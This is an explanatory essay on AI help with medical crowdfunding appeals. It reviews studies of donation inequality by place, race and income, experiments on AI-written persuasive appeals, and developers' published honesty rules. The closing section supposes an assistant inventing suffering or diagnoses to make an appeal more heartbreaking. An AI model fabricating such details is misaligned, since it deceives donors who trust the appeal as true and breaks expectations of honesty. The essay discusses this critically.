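# Should AI assistants help users write maximally persuasive appeals for charity and crowdfunding?

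## Medical crowdfunding and who receives the money

Medical crowdfunding is the practice of raising donations online for one person's health care and related costs, usually through a platform such as GoFundMe. The person in need, or someone close to them, writes an appeal for donations and sends it to everyone they know. Some of these writers now ask an AI assistant for help, either a general one or one offered on the platform's own site. Both kinds run on large language models, which learn to write from very large amounts of text and can turn a few plain notes into a moving appeal in seconds.

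Whether and how far AI assistants should help users make appeals more persuasive depends partly on what currently determines who gets the money. Most of the research concerns GoFundMe, which held more than 90% of the American market for donation crowdfunding, according to *A cross-sectional study of social inequities in medical crowdfunding campaigns* (Kenworthy, Dong and colleagues, 2020). GoFundMe's own figures, reported in Medical Xpress' *For the uninsured, crowdfunding provides little help in paying for health care* (2022), are more than 250,000 new medical campaigns a year, raising over $650 million.

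### How a campaign works

*Network Replication of Inequality in Medical Crowdsourced Funding* (Igra, 2020) divides a GoFundMe campaign into four stages. First, the organizer sets a dollar goal, uploads a main photo or video, and writes a short title and a "story" that explains the need. The organizer then shares the link on Facebook and by email, and friends, colleagues or fellow churchgoers may pass it on. Next, donors pay by card, and they can give more than once, leave a message or stay anonymous. Finally, the money arrives in regular bank deposits, and the organizer can close the campaign at any time. In 2020, GoFundMe took a 2.9% card-processing fee and asked donors for an optional tip.

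Most often, someone other than the beneficiary (the person who receives the money) writes the story. In Kenworthy and colleagues' random sample of 637 campaigns, only 20% of organizers were raising money for themselves. Parents ran 9% of the campaigns, other close relatives 22%, and friends or distant relatives 17%. In nearly a third of cases, the page did not make the relationship clear. Women organized 78% of the campaigns for other people.

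A visitor to a campaign page sees the photo first, then the opening of the story, and has to click to read the rest. Diep-Nguyen, Price and Yang point out in *Racial and Gender Favoritism in Crowdfunding* that anyone can start a campaign and nobody oversees what the page claims. Donors mostly have to take the organizer's word, which is easier because most of them know the organizer or someone who does. Very few campaigns go viral, and GoFundMe tells organizers that a campaign they do not share with friends and family will probably get no donations.

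Crowdfunding for routine medical care is much more common in the United States than in comparable countries. *A Comparison of Online Medical Crowdfunding* (Saleh, Ajufo et al., 2020) examined 3,396 campaigns in three countries. Among those that mainly sought money for treatment, routine care accounted for 78% in the United States, 22% in Canada and 27% in the United Kingdom. Nora Kenworthy told Science News that Canadians and Britons, who have some form of universal coverage, often crowdfund instead for lost wages, transport and child care (*Medical crowdfunding rarely helps those who need it most*, 2022).

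In the United States, 28.5 million people had no health insurance in 2017. Even among privately insured people under 65, 46% had a high-deductible plan in 2018, which required them to pay a large first part of any bill themselves. In a survey that Igra cites, 40% of white adults and 63% of Black adults said they could not pay a $1,000 medical bill within 30 days. The Simpson Center's *The Moral Failure of Crowdfunding Health Care* reports that of 200 campaigns Lauren Berliner and Kenworthy drew at random in 2016, 54% came from states that had declined to expand Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Only 39% of the population lived in those states. In Fortune's *GoFundMe has become a health care utility* (2024), the columnist describes regularly hearing from patients who have been told that GoFundMe is their best option.

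### "Make this as heartbreaking as you can"

An organizer might paste in a draft about a sister's leukemia and ask an assistant to make it as heartbreaking as possible. As an editing job, this is ordinary, since people have long asked better writers to look over important letters.

This is still a hard case because the people being asked for money are not part of the conversation, and the assistant has only the organizer's account to go on. It cannot look at the hospital bill or call the ward, and the platform has not checked the story either. Asking for the most persuasive appeal possible can also lead the assistant to invent suffering that is not in the organizer's notes.

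Refusing to help also does harm, probably to the wrong people. An organizer with a friend in marketing can get the same help from that friend, while one who turns to an AI assistant may be exhausted, ill, or bad at writing. A heartbreaking appeal also may not be effective at raising money, which is what the organizer wants.

All of this would matter less if writing didn't affect donations, or if donations went to the neediest people anyway. The second possibility is easier to check.

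### Few campaigns succeed, and a small number take most of the money

In nearly every count of completed campaigns, few reached their goal. In Berliner and Kenworthy's sample of 200, about 10% met their goal, and the average campaign raised $3,034. Kenworthy and colleagues found that 9.2% of their 637 campaigns did. The political sociologists Lukk and Schneiderhan, who analyzed data from nearly 2 million GoFundMe campaigns for their book *GoFailMe*, give a higher estimate of about 17% for American health and emergency campaigns.

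Goals are a poor measure, though, because organizers tend to ask for what seems reasonable. *Crowdfunding and global health disparities* reports that goals "frequently *understate*" what people need, so a campaign can reach its goal and still leave most of the bill unpaid. Dollars raised are a better measure. Lukk and Schneiderhan found that the highest-earning 5% of campaigns took about half of all the money on the site. Money was even more concentrated among campaigns during the COVID-19 pandemic, many of which were for businesses and their staff. The top 1% raised about a quarter of the funds and nearly half raised nothing, according to Quartz's *Nearly half of Covid-19 crowdfunding campaigns raised nothing*.

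In the largest national study, Kenworthy and Igra collected 437,596 medical campaigns from 2016 to 2020 and matched them to census data on the places they came from. The campaigns raised more than $2 billion in total, but the median campaign raised just under $2,000. Sixteen percent raised nothing, and fewer than 12% met their goal. Even these figures overstate how well campaigns do. In 2020, the newest year in the data, 33.8% of campaigns had raised nothing, compared with zero to 4% in earlier years. According to Medical Xpress, the researchers do not attribute this difference to the pandemic alone. Organizers or moderators seem to remove unfunded campaigns after about a year, so the older data leave out most campaigns that raised nothing.

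Kenworthy and Igra also sorted the 2020 campaigns by local household income. Areas in the top bracket ($73,000 to $130,000) accounted for just under 18% of campaigns and more than a quarter of the money. Areas in the bottom bracket ($19,000 to $47,000) accounted for 20% of campaigns and 12% of the money. On average, a campaign in the richest areas raised more than twice as much as one in the poorest. Mississippi, which has the highest share of residents with medical debt, raised the least of any state.

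GoFundMe's former chief executive Robert Solomon had called the idea that crowdfunding widens inequality "hogwash". Jeremy Snyder, a health researcher who was not part of the study, told Science News that the new data disproved Solomon's claim. Snyder has the stronger case on the absolute amounts raised, because a scan costs the same whatever the patient's income. Relative to income, though, the poorer areas may do no worse, since incomes in the two brackets differ by about as much as the amounts raised.

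Doerstling, Engelhard and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Medical Conditions and Area Deprivation on Fundraising Success*, asked whether differences in illness could explain this gap. They took 89,645 medical campaigns from 2010 to 2020, used software to identify which of eleven broad disease groups appeared in each story, and ranked counties by a deprivation index that combines measures such as unemployment, poverty, insurance, schooling and internet access. With disease, year and fundraising goal held constant, campaigns in the least deprived quarter of counties raised 48% more than those in the most deprived quarter. The difference came mainly from the number of donations, since the average gift hardly varied.

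The disease itself also affected how much campaigns raised. Campaigns that mentioned cancer raised 25% more than those that did not. Those that mentioned an endocrine disease such as diabetes raised 11% less, and those that mentioned a mental health disorder raised 8% less. The researchers suspect that donors blame patients for having diabetes, which is plausible, but they had no data on what donors thought.

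The two large studies disagree about whether poorer areas start more campaigns. Kenworthy and Igra found more campaigns in low-income and under-insured communities, while Doerstling and colleagues found that the most deprived counties had 6.7% of the population but only 3.8% of campaigns. Differences in method may fully explain this, since one study used income, the other used a composite index, and the areas they compared differed in size. Both found that poorer areas received less money, with the most deprived counties receiving 2.5% of the total. Because both studies used data about places, they don't show how well off a given organizer was.

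### Race and gender

GoFundMe's search engine favors campaigns that are already popular, so Kenworthy and colleagues searched every American zip code in July 2016, listed 165,925 medical campaigns, and drew their sample at random from that list. Three raters of different racial backgrounds then coded how a visitor would perceive each recipient's race. Black recipients made up 8.5% of the sample, compared with 12.7% of the population, and Black women were especially underrepresented. The average donation was $84, and donations to Black recipients were on average about $22 smaller than those to comparable white recipients. That estimate is based on 52 Black recipients and has an uncertainty range of $2 to $42.

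They also found that people of color received fewer donations, roughly 6% fewer for Black recipients and 16% fewer for other non-white recipients. The difference remained after they controlled for the organizer's number of Facebook friends. This result deserves less confidence than its tiny p-values suggest, because their statistical model assumes that donation counts vary far less than these did and overstates certainty when that assumption fails. The recipient's gender made little difference.

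Later studies with larger samples found a similar gap using other methods. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Investigating Racial Disparities in Cancer Crowdfunding*, ran facial recognition software on the cover photos of 104,809 cancer campaigns and found that average donations were 17.7% higher for white people than for Black people, with no significant difference in the number of donations. Machado, Perez and Papanicolas (2024), in *The role of race and ethnicity in health care crowdfunding*, inferred race from the organizer's name and location in 19,711 transplant-related campaigns. White organizers raised a median of $3,050, Hispanic organizers $2,470 and Black organizers $2,343, although the median goal was $10,000 in all three groups. Software makes mistakes about both faces and names, but it is somewhat reassuring that these two methods and the earlier one all found a gap in the same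 direction.

*Racial and gender disparities among highly successful medical crowdfunding campaigns* (2023) profiled the 827 most successful medical campaigns on GoFundMe at one moment in 2020. White men had the greatest representation, while Black and Asian people, and Black women in particular, were heavily underrepresented. The campaigns also had attractive pictures and well-crafted stories, but the study can't show that these features led to success, because it included only successful campaigns. Many failed campaigns may have had well-crafted stories too.

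Cai, Kamarudin and colleagues (2025), in *Health inequities in medical crowdfunding*, reviewed 33 studies, 17 of them American and 7 Chinese, and found disparities by place, race, education and income throughout. They list the ability to write a persuasive story among the causes, along with networks and platforms' promotion of campaigns that start well. Most of this research was not designed to measure how much the ability to write a persuasive story contributes.

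### How much of the gap comes from the writing

The case for helping users write these appeals starts with Berliner and Kenworthy, who read 200 campaigns and found that the most tragic stories did not necessarily draw the most support. Donors favored problems with a visible solution and organizers who were comfortable using hashtags, pictures and frequent updates. Berliner and Kenworthy compared two campaigns. "Team SuperVan", for a young boy with cancer, had uplifting slogans, photos and clear reports on his treatment, and raised about $13,450. "Family in Need" vaguely described chronic illness, surgeries, two sons with an autism diagnosis and a threatened foreclosure, included a single image, and raised $550. Berliner told the Simpson Center that "the more deeply a family is suffering, the harder it is to distill."

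The contrast is vivid, but it proves little about the effect of the writing. The two campaigns differ in illness, the age of the person at the center, the number of separate needs, and very likely in whom the organizers knew, so we can't tell from this pair what changing the writing alone would have done.

Silver, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Neighborhood Deprivation Index With Success in Cancer Care Crowdfunding*, came closer to separating the role of the writing from that of the neighborhood. They searched the text of 144,061 cancer campaigns for words that signal nine features, such as the patient's bravery or kindness, or details of the treatment and its cost. Then they estimated how much more money campaigns with each feature raised, holding neighborhood deprivation, fundraising goal, year, shares and number of contributors constant.

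| Feature of the text | Share of campaigns, least deprived counties | Share of campaigns, most deprived counties | Difference in money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravery | 30.2% | 25.7% | +15.4% |
| Warmth | 19.7% | 14.8% | +13.8% |
| Fighting metaphors | 58.4% | 54.4% | +11.9% |
| Type of cancer | 83.9% | 81.5% | +9.6% |
| Out-of-pocket costs | 41.8% | 37.1% | +7.4% |
| Type of treatment | 68.2% | 64.4% | +6.6% |
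| Self-reliance | 15.8% | 12.4% | +5.2% |
| Insurance | 27.6% | 28.2% | +1.4% |
| Gratitude | 72.1% | 70.7% | no clear difference |

The associations in the last column may be partly causal, but surely not entirely, because a page that mentions everything is long and written by an organizer with time to spare, perhaps about a patient with many devoted friends. If they were entirely causal, a text with all nine features would raise nearly twice as much as a text with none.

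The middle columns, which matter more for the gap between rich and poor places, show that organizers in deprived counties use nearly all the helpful features less often, but only by a few percentage points. Multiplying each difference in use by the money associated with that feature and adding the results gives a shortfall of less than 3%. After controlling for the text, campaigns in the most deprived counties still raised 26% less than those in the least deprived. This evidence suggests that writing could make a large difference to one campaign while explaining very little of the gap between places.

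There are two reasons not to lean too hard on that 3%. A keyword search detects that the word "brave" appears somewhere; it cannot tell a good paragraph from a bad one, and quality may differ between counties much more than vocabulary does. And by holding the number of contributors fixed, the model hides whatever writing does to bring in more donors. (It hides part of the effect of place as well, for the same reason.)

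Other attempts to measure the text have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found no link between the length of the description and the average gift. In a Chinese study that Cai and colleagues summarize, patients with a college education raised 88% more than those without. Their stories were more detailed, but they also had more school friends who vouched for them and shared the appeal. People who write well also tend to have useful contacts, and researchers can rarely separate the two effects using data from finished campaigns.

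*Racial Disparities in Medical Crowdfunding* (Zhu, 2024) analyzed 1,127 campaigns and found that beneficiaries of color received significantly fewer donations than white beneficiaries, partly because people shared their campaigns less. Campaigns with more humanizing details, which present the beneficiary as a particular person, received more donations overall, but they were not shared more, and the racial gap was no smaller among them. For men of color, more humanizing detail was associated with fewer donations. Zhu looked for this last pattern only after seeing the main results, so it could be chance, but it gives some reason to doubt that more humanizing stories help all beneficiaries equally.

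### Donors' wealth, and the face in the photo

Igra analyzed 2,618 campaigns, hand-coded for the recipient's apparent race and ethnicity. He estimated how much each recipient's network could afford to give, based on where its members lived and their likely race. Black and Hispanic recipients got fewer and smaller donations than white and Asian recipients. The difference in the number of donations largely disappeared once he accounted for the network's estimated means. People whose friends have little money to spare get fewer donations, however good the appeal.

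Igra found no difference by race in sharing, which is free, but Zhu later reported one. The studies used different samples and measures, and neither settles the question. The answer matters to anyone who writes appeals, because a text that people want to pass on could help if the main obstacle is a lack of sharing, but could do little if it is a lack of money.

The network's financial means did not fully explain the size of donations, which also varied by race. Donors of every race tended to give the most to white recipients and the least to Black recipients. Igra offers discrimination as one possible reason, but his data could not establish it because networks differ in ways that zip codes do not capture.

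In April and May 2020, Diep-Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment on GoFundMe with a charity that bought surgical masks for poorly supplied clinics. The campaign page stayed the same except for the fundraiser's profile photo, which rotated at random among a white man, a white woman, a minority man and a minority woman. Visits that showed a white face brought in 41% more than visits that showed a minority face, and visits that showed a man's face brought in 58% more than those that showed a woman's. Because the photos rotated at random, they caused these differences.

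It is less certain why the photos mattered, because there were only four faces, and both minority fundraisers were Asian, in the first months of a pandemic that had stirred up hostility to Asian Americans. The researchers therefore repeated the test as a survey experiment with three photos for each combination of race and gender, adding Black and Hispanic faces and a second cause, financial help for cancer patients. They found similar gaps. When participants saw the charity's logo instead of a face, they gave about as much as they gave to minority or female fundraisers, and less than they gave to white or male ones. The bias therefore looks more like extra trust in white or male fundraisers than hostility toward the others. But the photos showed doctors asking on behalf of a charity, and donors may react differently to a sick person they know.

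The survey experiment also varied the text at random, which almost none of the other research does. Some participants read a detailed description with specifics and links for checking them, and others read a generic one. The added detail made a negligible difference to what people gave and to the gaps between fundraisers. A follow-up suggested that this was because readers took in the details only when the description was short and the details stood out. Updates with photos of nurses and doctors holding the masks, which showed that the money had been used, raised contributions by about 41% and narrowed the gaps. Telling participants that the fundraiser had a Harvard degree also raised contributions and narrowed the gaps, but a degree from the University of Missouri–Kansas City did not. The experiment did not compare a moving story with a dull one.

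In *The Cost of a Smile*, Yazdani, Chakravarty and Inman (2025) studied over 4,100 campaigns and found that strong facial emotion in the photo tended to backfire for Black beneficiaries because donors discounted it. White beneficiaries with similar expressions seemed to be in real distress and received more. The paper advises organizers to counter this with emotional storytelling about the beneficiary's specific hardships, which is hard to reconcile with Zhu's result for men of color. Both analyses are observational on this point, so the advice is a reasonable guess that still needs testing.

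### What better prose could change

Many campaigns leave out basic information. The software that Doerstling and colleagues used found no disease in 17% of the stories. When they read 100 of those, three quarters either gave no diagnosis or described the condition only vaguely. Among the cancer campaigns that Silver and colleagues collected, a third named no treatment and 59% did not mention out-of-pocket costs. An assistant could fix this by asking the organizer a few questions and putting the answers in the opening lines, which readers see before they click. Nobody has shown that including these details causes people to give more, but the associations are fairly consistent, and adding them doesn't require making the story sadder. It would also save work for organizers, who are often caring for the patient.

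Being specific will not help everyone raise more money. Campaigns that mention diabetes raise less, but a truthful appeal for someone with diabetes has to mention it, so honest rewording cannot avoid this disadvantage.

A rewrite also can't do much about the audience. The organizer still has the same photo and the same contacts, whose incomes haven't changed. The best-supported explanations of the gap between richer and poorer places, and of much of the gap between races, depend on these factors. A better text might persuade a few more people to forward the link, and so reach donors outside the organizer's circle, but Zhu found no sign that humanizing detail has this effect.

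"Family in Need" is the sort of page an assistant could improve most. A new draft could name the surgeries, separate the medical bills from the mortgage, and ask for help with one of them first. How much more than $550 the family would have raised with it depends on how many people opened the link and what they could spare, and GoFundMe does not release page-view data to researchers.

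## How much AI writing help changes what donors give

Most large studies of GoFundMe use campaigns from 2020 or earlier, when organizers had to write their own stories or find someone who would. Now the platform offers to draft them. AI helps write 80% of the titles on the site, according to GoFundMe's *The AI Revolution is Here and It's Redefining the Future* (2025), a sponsored article. The more money this help raises, the more a family loses when an assistant refuses it, and the more reason other families have to worry about who gets it.

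### The platforms' tools, and what the companies say about them

In March 2026, GoFundMe launched a "smart fundraising coach" for organizers in the United States. Organizers answer questions about their situation, and the coach drafts a title and story, proposes a goal and writes social media posts. It then recommends whom to share the link with and when to follow up, and sends reminders by text and email. GoFundMe (2026) says that campaigns made with the coach have had stronger early results, including more money raised. On that basis, the company expects the coach to bring in an additional $125 million in the United States in 2026.

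GoFundMe said people had already used its AI tools more than 80 million times. Between 65% and 75% of the early users it surveyed said its AI fundraising coach made them feel less stressed, less alone and more confident. Tim Cadogan, the chief executive, told Fast Company that most users adopt one of the suggested titles, and that these typically do better than titles people write themselves. The article is also on QOSHE as *GoFundMe launches AI fundraising coach to help people raise more money* (2026).

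All of these are company statements, and the $125 million is a forecast. GoFundMe raises more than $50 million a week, or about $2.6 billion a year, so the coach would add just under 5%. The company describes no control group, and organizers who answer a coach's questions on the first day may have more energy, or more friends to write to, than those who skip it. Even if the coach did cause the whole increase, its reminders might have contributed more than its help with writing.

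JustGiving, a British platform where people raise money for charities, added a tool called Story Enhancer in 2023. Civil Society's *JustGiving launches ‘UK’s first’ AI fundraising coach* (2026) describes it as the first use of generative AI by a British fundraising platform. The user picks three words for the tone they want, and the tool rewrites their draft and tidies its structure. JustGiving built it because many people weren't writing anything. UK Fundraising (2023) reported that users created more than 850,000 pages in the year before the launch, and that 35% of those pages kept the platform's pre-written text.

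JustGiving's *AI in Fundraising* says that people who customize their story can raise up to 65% more, that a fifth of those who create a page use the AI tool, and that 98% of the tool's users felt more confident launching their page. The 65% figure compares people who customized their story with people who didn't, and the first group probably also put more effort into everything else, so it isn't evidence about AI.

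The confidence figures might matter, even if they serve as marketing. JustGiving's researchers noticed that people with dyslexia or anxiety seemed to need more support when creating a page, partly because they worried about whether their story would look legitimate to others. If a tool gets someone to ask who would otherwise have been too embarrassed, it has raised money even if its prose is no better than theirs. None of the experiments on AI-written appeals measure this effect, because in all of them somebody is already asking.

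### What a controlled test would need

GoFundMe could measure how its coach affects donations by offering it to a random half of new organizers and comparing the money raised by each half. The comparison should include organizers who didn't use the coach and campaigns that raised nothing. Randomizing the offer keeps the results from being skewed by keener organizers choosing the tool. To measure the effect of the writing help separately, GoFundMe could give a third group the reminders and the advice on sharing but no drafting.

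Studies also need to control for length, since AI systems tend to write more than people do. The registered trial *AI-Augmented Crowdfunding Campaign* does this by showing participants either a real campaign introduction, a version that an AI has rewritten using findings from fundraising research, or a version that an AI has only made longer.

A harder problem is that campaigns compete for donors. If coached campaigns take money from uncoached ones, the difference between the two halves will overstate how much new money the coach brings in. The platform could avoid this by offering the coach to everyone in some regions and to no one in others, then comparing total donations by region.

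Tests on this scale are practical. In early 2026, Fundraise Up, which sells donation software, tested AI-written copy for 36 days on about 108,000 visitors to a screen that invites donors to give monthly. It changed only the copy. *A Field Experiment in Local Personalization for Charitable Crowdfunding* (Rhue, Avery and Clark, 2026) describes a large randomized field experiment on personalized outreach to donors. As of early December 2026, no crowdfunding platform seems to have published a randomized test of a tool that drafts campaign stories.

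### Six posts and ten cents

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the writing itself. It reports two preregistered online experiments, meaning that the researchers filed their analysis plan before collecting data. The first had 658 American participants and the second 642. Each participant saw six Twitter-style posts for six real cancer research charities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 preview had written three of the posts and people had written the other three, but participants didn't know this. Each participant had a $0.10 bonus to keep or divide among the charities, and the researchers promised to pass the donations on.

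The model and the human writers received similar core instructions: be persuasive, feel free to use emotional language, avoid false claims, ask for a donation now, and stay within 280 characters. In the first experiment, the writers were students with academic training in behavioral science. In the second, they were members of the public, and the writers of the ten most successful posts each won $10. Both experiments used the same AI posts.

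| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 16 students trained in behavioral science | 164 members of the public |
| Average share of the bonus given to an AI post | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| Average share given to a human post | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| How donors split what they gave, AI to human | 52.7% to 47.3% | 55.3% to 44.7% |
| Persuasiveness rating out of 7, AI to human | 5.09 to 4.84 | 4.81 to 4.46 |

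The AI posts raised 12% more than those of the trained writers and 27% more than those of the public, and chance is an unlikely explanation for either difference (p = .014 and .004). But the differences came to less than a third of a cent per post, and who wrote the post accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in donations.

Those percentages probably overstate the benefit of AI writing, because participants divided a fixed ten cents among posts on a single page. When a participant moves one cent from a human post to an AI post, the gap between them grows by two cents. If the AI posts took all their extra money from the human ones, total giving didn't rise, and an AI post raised only about 6% more in the first experiment and 12% more in the second than an average post would have raised if people had written all six. Caffier and colleagues carefully checked whether the fixed budget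 had created the preference for AI posts and found that it hadn't. But every participant saw both kinds of post, so these data can't show whether AI writing made anyone more generous overall.

The human posts did worse in the second experiment, and the researchers suggest that members of the public may write less well than behavioral science students. This fits the idea that AI helps weaker writers most. But the participants also differed between the two experiments, and neither experiment tested what most organizers would do, which is give an assistant their own draft to improve.

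The AI's winning posts used more positive emotion and moral language than the human-written ones, and about the same amount of negative emotion. They also had longer words, a harder reading level, and lower scores on a software measure of how authentic a text sounds. The researchers compared the wording only after the fact, so it's unclear which of these differences helped. The experiment also didn't test appeals written to be as heartbreaking as possible, which some organizers may ask for.

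### Fitting the appeal to the reader

Caffier and colleagues also tested personalizing posts to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Every participant saw two generic posts, two aimed at someone like them, and two aimed at someone unlike them. For example, one of the mismatched posts shown to an older, religious, right-leaning man might be meant for young, secular, left-leaning women.

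In the first experiment, personalized posts raised no more than generic ones, but in the second they drew 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. The researchers think this is because the human writers in the second experiment were writing for their own demographic group, which is easier. That can't fully explain the difference, since the AI posts were the same in both experiments and the benefit of personalization in the second did not differ significantly between AI and human posts.

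Mismatched posts raised the least in the first experiment, but in the second they raised about as much as generic ones (11.0%). The effect on ratings was more consistent, with participants in both experiments rating the AI's mismatched posts clearly less persuasive than its generic ones. Human-written posts got similar ratings whether or not they matched the reader, possibly because the human writers had tailored them less.

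The wider research is also inconsistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, describes one study in which readers judged political ads more persuasive when the ads matched their personality, and another in which messages that GPT-4 had targeted at particular groups did no better than good generic ones.

Personalization is more promising in medical crowdfunding than in a stream of posts to strangers, because the organizer knows the readers. They can tell an assistant that one message is for the patient's church and another is for former colleagues. Hope, the coaching chatbot that JustGiving launched in May 2026, first asks fundraisers about the donors they want to reach and then recommends personalized outreach messages, according to UK Fundraising's *JustGiving launches Hope, the “UK’s first AI Fundraising Coach”* (2026). An assistant that doesn't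 know who will read the appeal should ask, or else write one plain version for everybody, because guessing has drawbacks and, on this evidence, little benefit.

### Larger effects in other settings

Two other lines of work have found effects much larger than a fraction of a cent. White, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, asked about 1,950 Americans to divide $1 between their favorite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which evaluators rate among the most effective charities. Some then read a persuasive LLM-written message, some had a persuasive conversation with an LLM, and a control group had a non-persuasive conversation with one. The message raised donations to the foundation by 28.7% and the persuasive conversation raised them by about 46%.

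The message is the better guide to crowdfunding, since a crowdfunding page can't reply to donors. But total giving was fixed, and every extra cent for malaria came out of a participant's favorite charity, so the experiment measured only how far AI can redirect money. The researchers also didn't compare the AI's message with a human-written one, and a good human writer might have done as well. *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, the preprint on the same experiment, presents the result as proof that donors respond to evidence when it is compelling enough. A family raising money for surgery can't make the malaria charity's argument about how much good a dollar does, but it can make a smaller one by telling donors exactly what their money will pay for.

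*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence with real money and a recent model. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants chatted by text with a canvasser or the AI for about ten minutes, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group that had a neutral chat, participants gave 6.6 pence more on average after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI. The researchers had instructed the model to share concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

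This is an impressive result for the AI, but the advantage may not survive the move from a chat to a written page. In the same project's experiments on political opinions, the AI produced nearly 300 words almost instantly, while champion debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been through coaching. A person writing an appeal has no clock running and can put in every relevant fact, so much of the AI's lead in conversation may come from something that doesn't matter here. (The slowed-down AI argued only about politics, so this is an inference about donations.)

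The effect also faded. In September 2026, about four and a half months after the chats, the researchers gave the same participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated. This hardly matters for a single urgent appeal, but it does for a family that has to ask repeatedly during a long illness.

### A platform where the tool seems to have backfired

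By contrast, Xiang and Ye (2025) found that introducing an AI writing assistant lowered fundraising performance on a leading crowdfunding platform. Their short conference paper, *Impact of Introducing an AI Writing Assistant in Charitable Crowdfunding*, is based on the platform's past records. They had predicted the drop from language expectancy theory, according to which readers expect a certain kind of language from a certain kind of speaker and react badly when they don't get it. For example, donors may trust a frightened sister's page less, without quite knowing why, if it reads like a charity's newsletter.

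That would reconcile the result with the experiments, in which the appeals came from charities, since people expect charities to sound polished. It also fits some advice on GoFundMe's site that organizers should use AI to help them think, not to tell their story for them, although GoFundMe's coach will draft the story if they let it.

Archival data leave room for other explanations. A writing tool makes it easier to start a campaign, so it may bring in people with weaker networks or less time, and the platform's average could fall even if every text improved. The platform may also have changed other things around the same time. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, a larger study of Change.org, partly avoids the first problem by following people who wrote petitions both before and after the site added an AI tool. It found no improvement for them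 either. Supporters of a petition give a signature rather than money, so this only indirectly supports Xiang and Ye. Still, two studies of real platforms have now found no gain, which is a reason to doubt GoFundMe's forecast.

### From the laboratory to a friend's hospital bill

Participants in the experiments were giving away small amounts that a researcher had just handed them. When only ten cents is at stake, a slightly better sentence can tip the choice. Someone deciding whether to send $50 of their own money to a colleague will think about the colleague, the rent and what other people at work have given, so the wording probably matters less.

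The experimenters also paid people to read, whereas a real appeal has to get people to open it and keep reading past the first few lines. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies in AI conversations. All worked about equally well, raising petition signatures by 16 to 24 percentage points. The researchers suggest that getting people to engage at all may matter more than which technique is used. In another of their experiments, AI conversations raised donations to the petitions' sponsors by 4.9% of a bonus, well below the 21.3% in the contest with the canvassers, so the effect varies a good deal even within paid surveys.

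Across the same project's experimental conditions, how far a conversation changed people's views had almost no relation to how many of them then signed (r = 0.05). Asking readers whether they find an assistant's draft persuasive may therefore not predict whether they will act on it.

AI help could make an appeal work better or worse on friends than on strangers. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found, in an exploratory analysis, that the AI's effect on action was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A patient's friends mostly sympathize but haven't yet given, so a clear request might work better on them than on strangers. But friends already know much of the story. They also know how the organizer normally writes, and will notice a change in style sooner than strangers will.

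Almost none of this work concerns patients. The experiments use well-known charities, such as Save the Children, so donors don't have to wonder whether the recipient is real. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes an experiment with a fictional sick girl as the beneficiary, but the experiment varied who appeared to be telling her story. Xu's *How AI can help — and hurt — when people fundraise* (2024) reports that chatbots made medical crowdfunding appeals more effective until donors learned that an AI was involved. *AI helps until you say it does*, by Niu, Wang and colleagues, reports the same reversal with charity letters. Before that reversal, their AI and human letters had raised donations by similar amounts, so even the small advantage that Caffier and colleagues found isn't universal.

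The age of the models is the one difference that suggests the experiments might understate the effect. GPT-4.5 is well behind the systems available to organizers at the end of 2026, and a 280-character post gives any writer little room to stand out. A newer model with a full page and the organizer's real notes could write considerably better appeals than the posts in that experiment.

After correcting for the shared budget, the Caffier experiments imply a gain of 6% to 12%. For a campaign that raises the median of just under $2,000, that would be worth about $120 to $240. This is a rough guess for an ordinary, competently written page. An organizer whose draft leaves out the diagnosis has more to gain, and one whose plain letter already sounds like them might lose money by letting an assistant polish it.

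## Deciding whether to help, and when to decline

An assistant asked to make the leukemia appeal as heartbreaking as possible can comply fully, inventing details if the organizer's notes have too few. It can also write the most moving appeal the facts support and ask for any that are missing, or it can decline. The second option seems right for nearly all of these requests, but developers' published rules only partly explain why.

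### What the developers' rules cover

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), its current statement of how its AI assistant Claude should behave. Under its strict honesty standards, Claude should avoid even white lies, such as claiming to love an unwelcome gift. But these standards cover only sincere assertions, which a speaker puts forward as true in their own voice. A persuasive essay written on request is exempt because it is a performative assertion, which both sides know is not the speaker's own view.

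An appeal is performative between the assistant and the organizer, since both know that Claude is not claiming to have a sister when it drafts "my sister has leukemia". But donors read that sentence as a sincere statement by the organizer and take the diagnosis as fact, whereas readers of a persuasive essay know to discount what it says.

According to Askell and Carlsmith, whether Claude should help with a task that involves deceiving somebody depends on the harm it would do and on Claude's broader values, not on the honesty rules. They don't want Claude to produce deceptive or harmful "artifacts" (including essays, code and summaries) or to help people who are trying to deceive or harm others. An appeal for a patient who does not exist would be a deceptive artifact, but one that describes a real illness vividly need not be.

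Most of the factors for weighing harm favor helping. Few organizers are likely to be lying, a friend or another assistant could write the same text, and a cheated donor usually loses a modest sum. But donors have not consented to being deceived, and one false appeal can reach many of them.

Claude is still making sincere claims when it tells the organizer that a new draft will raise more money or that it has added nothing to the notes, so those claims have to be true. The first would usually be an overstatement, because the measured gains are small and uncertain. Askell and Carlsmith also hold Claude to a higher standard for things it does unasked. An organizer who wants a heartbreaking appeal has not asked for a made-up scene of her nephew crying at the hospital window, so Claude is at fault if it adds one.

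OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reaches a similar result in a different way. Its *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025) has a default rule against misleading third parties, which would include donors, but a user can override it with an explicit instruction. If an organizer explicitly asks for an appeal with a false diagnosis, a separate rule against helping with illicit behavior applies, and users cannot override that one.

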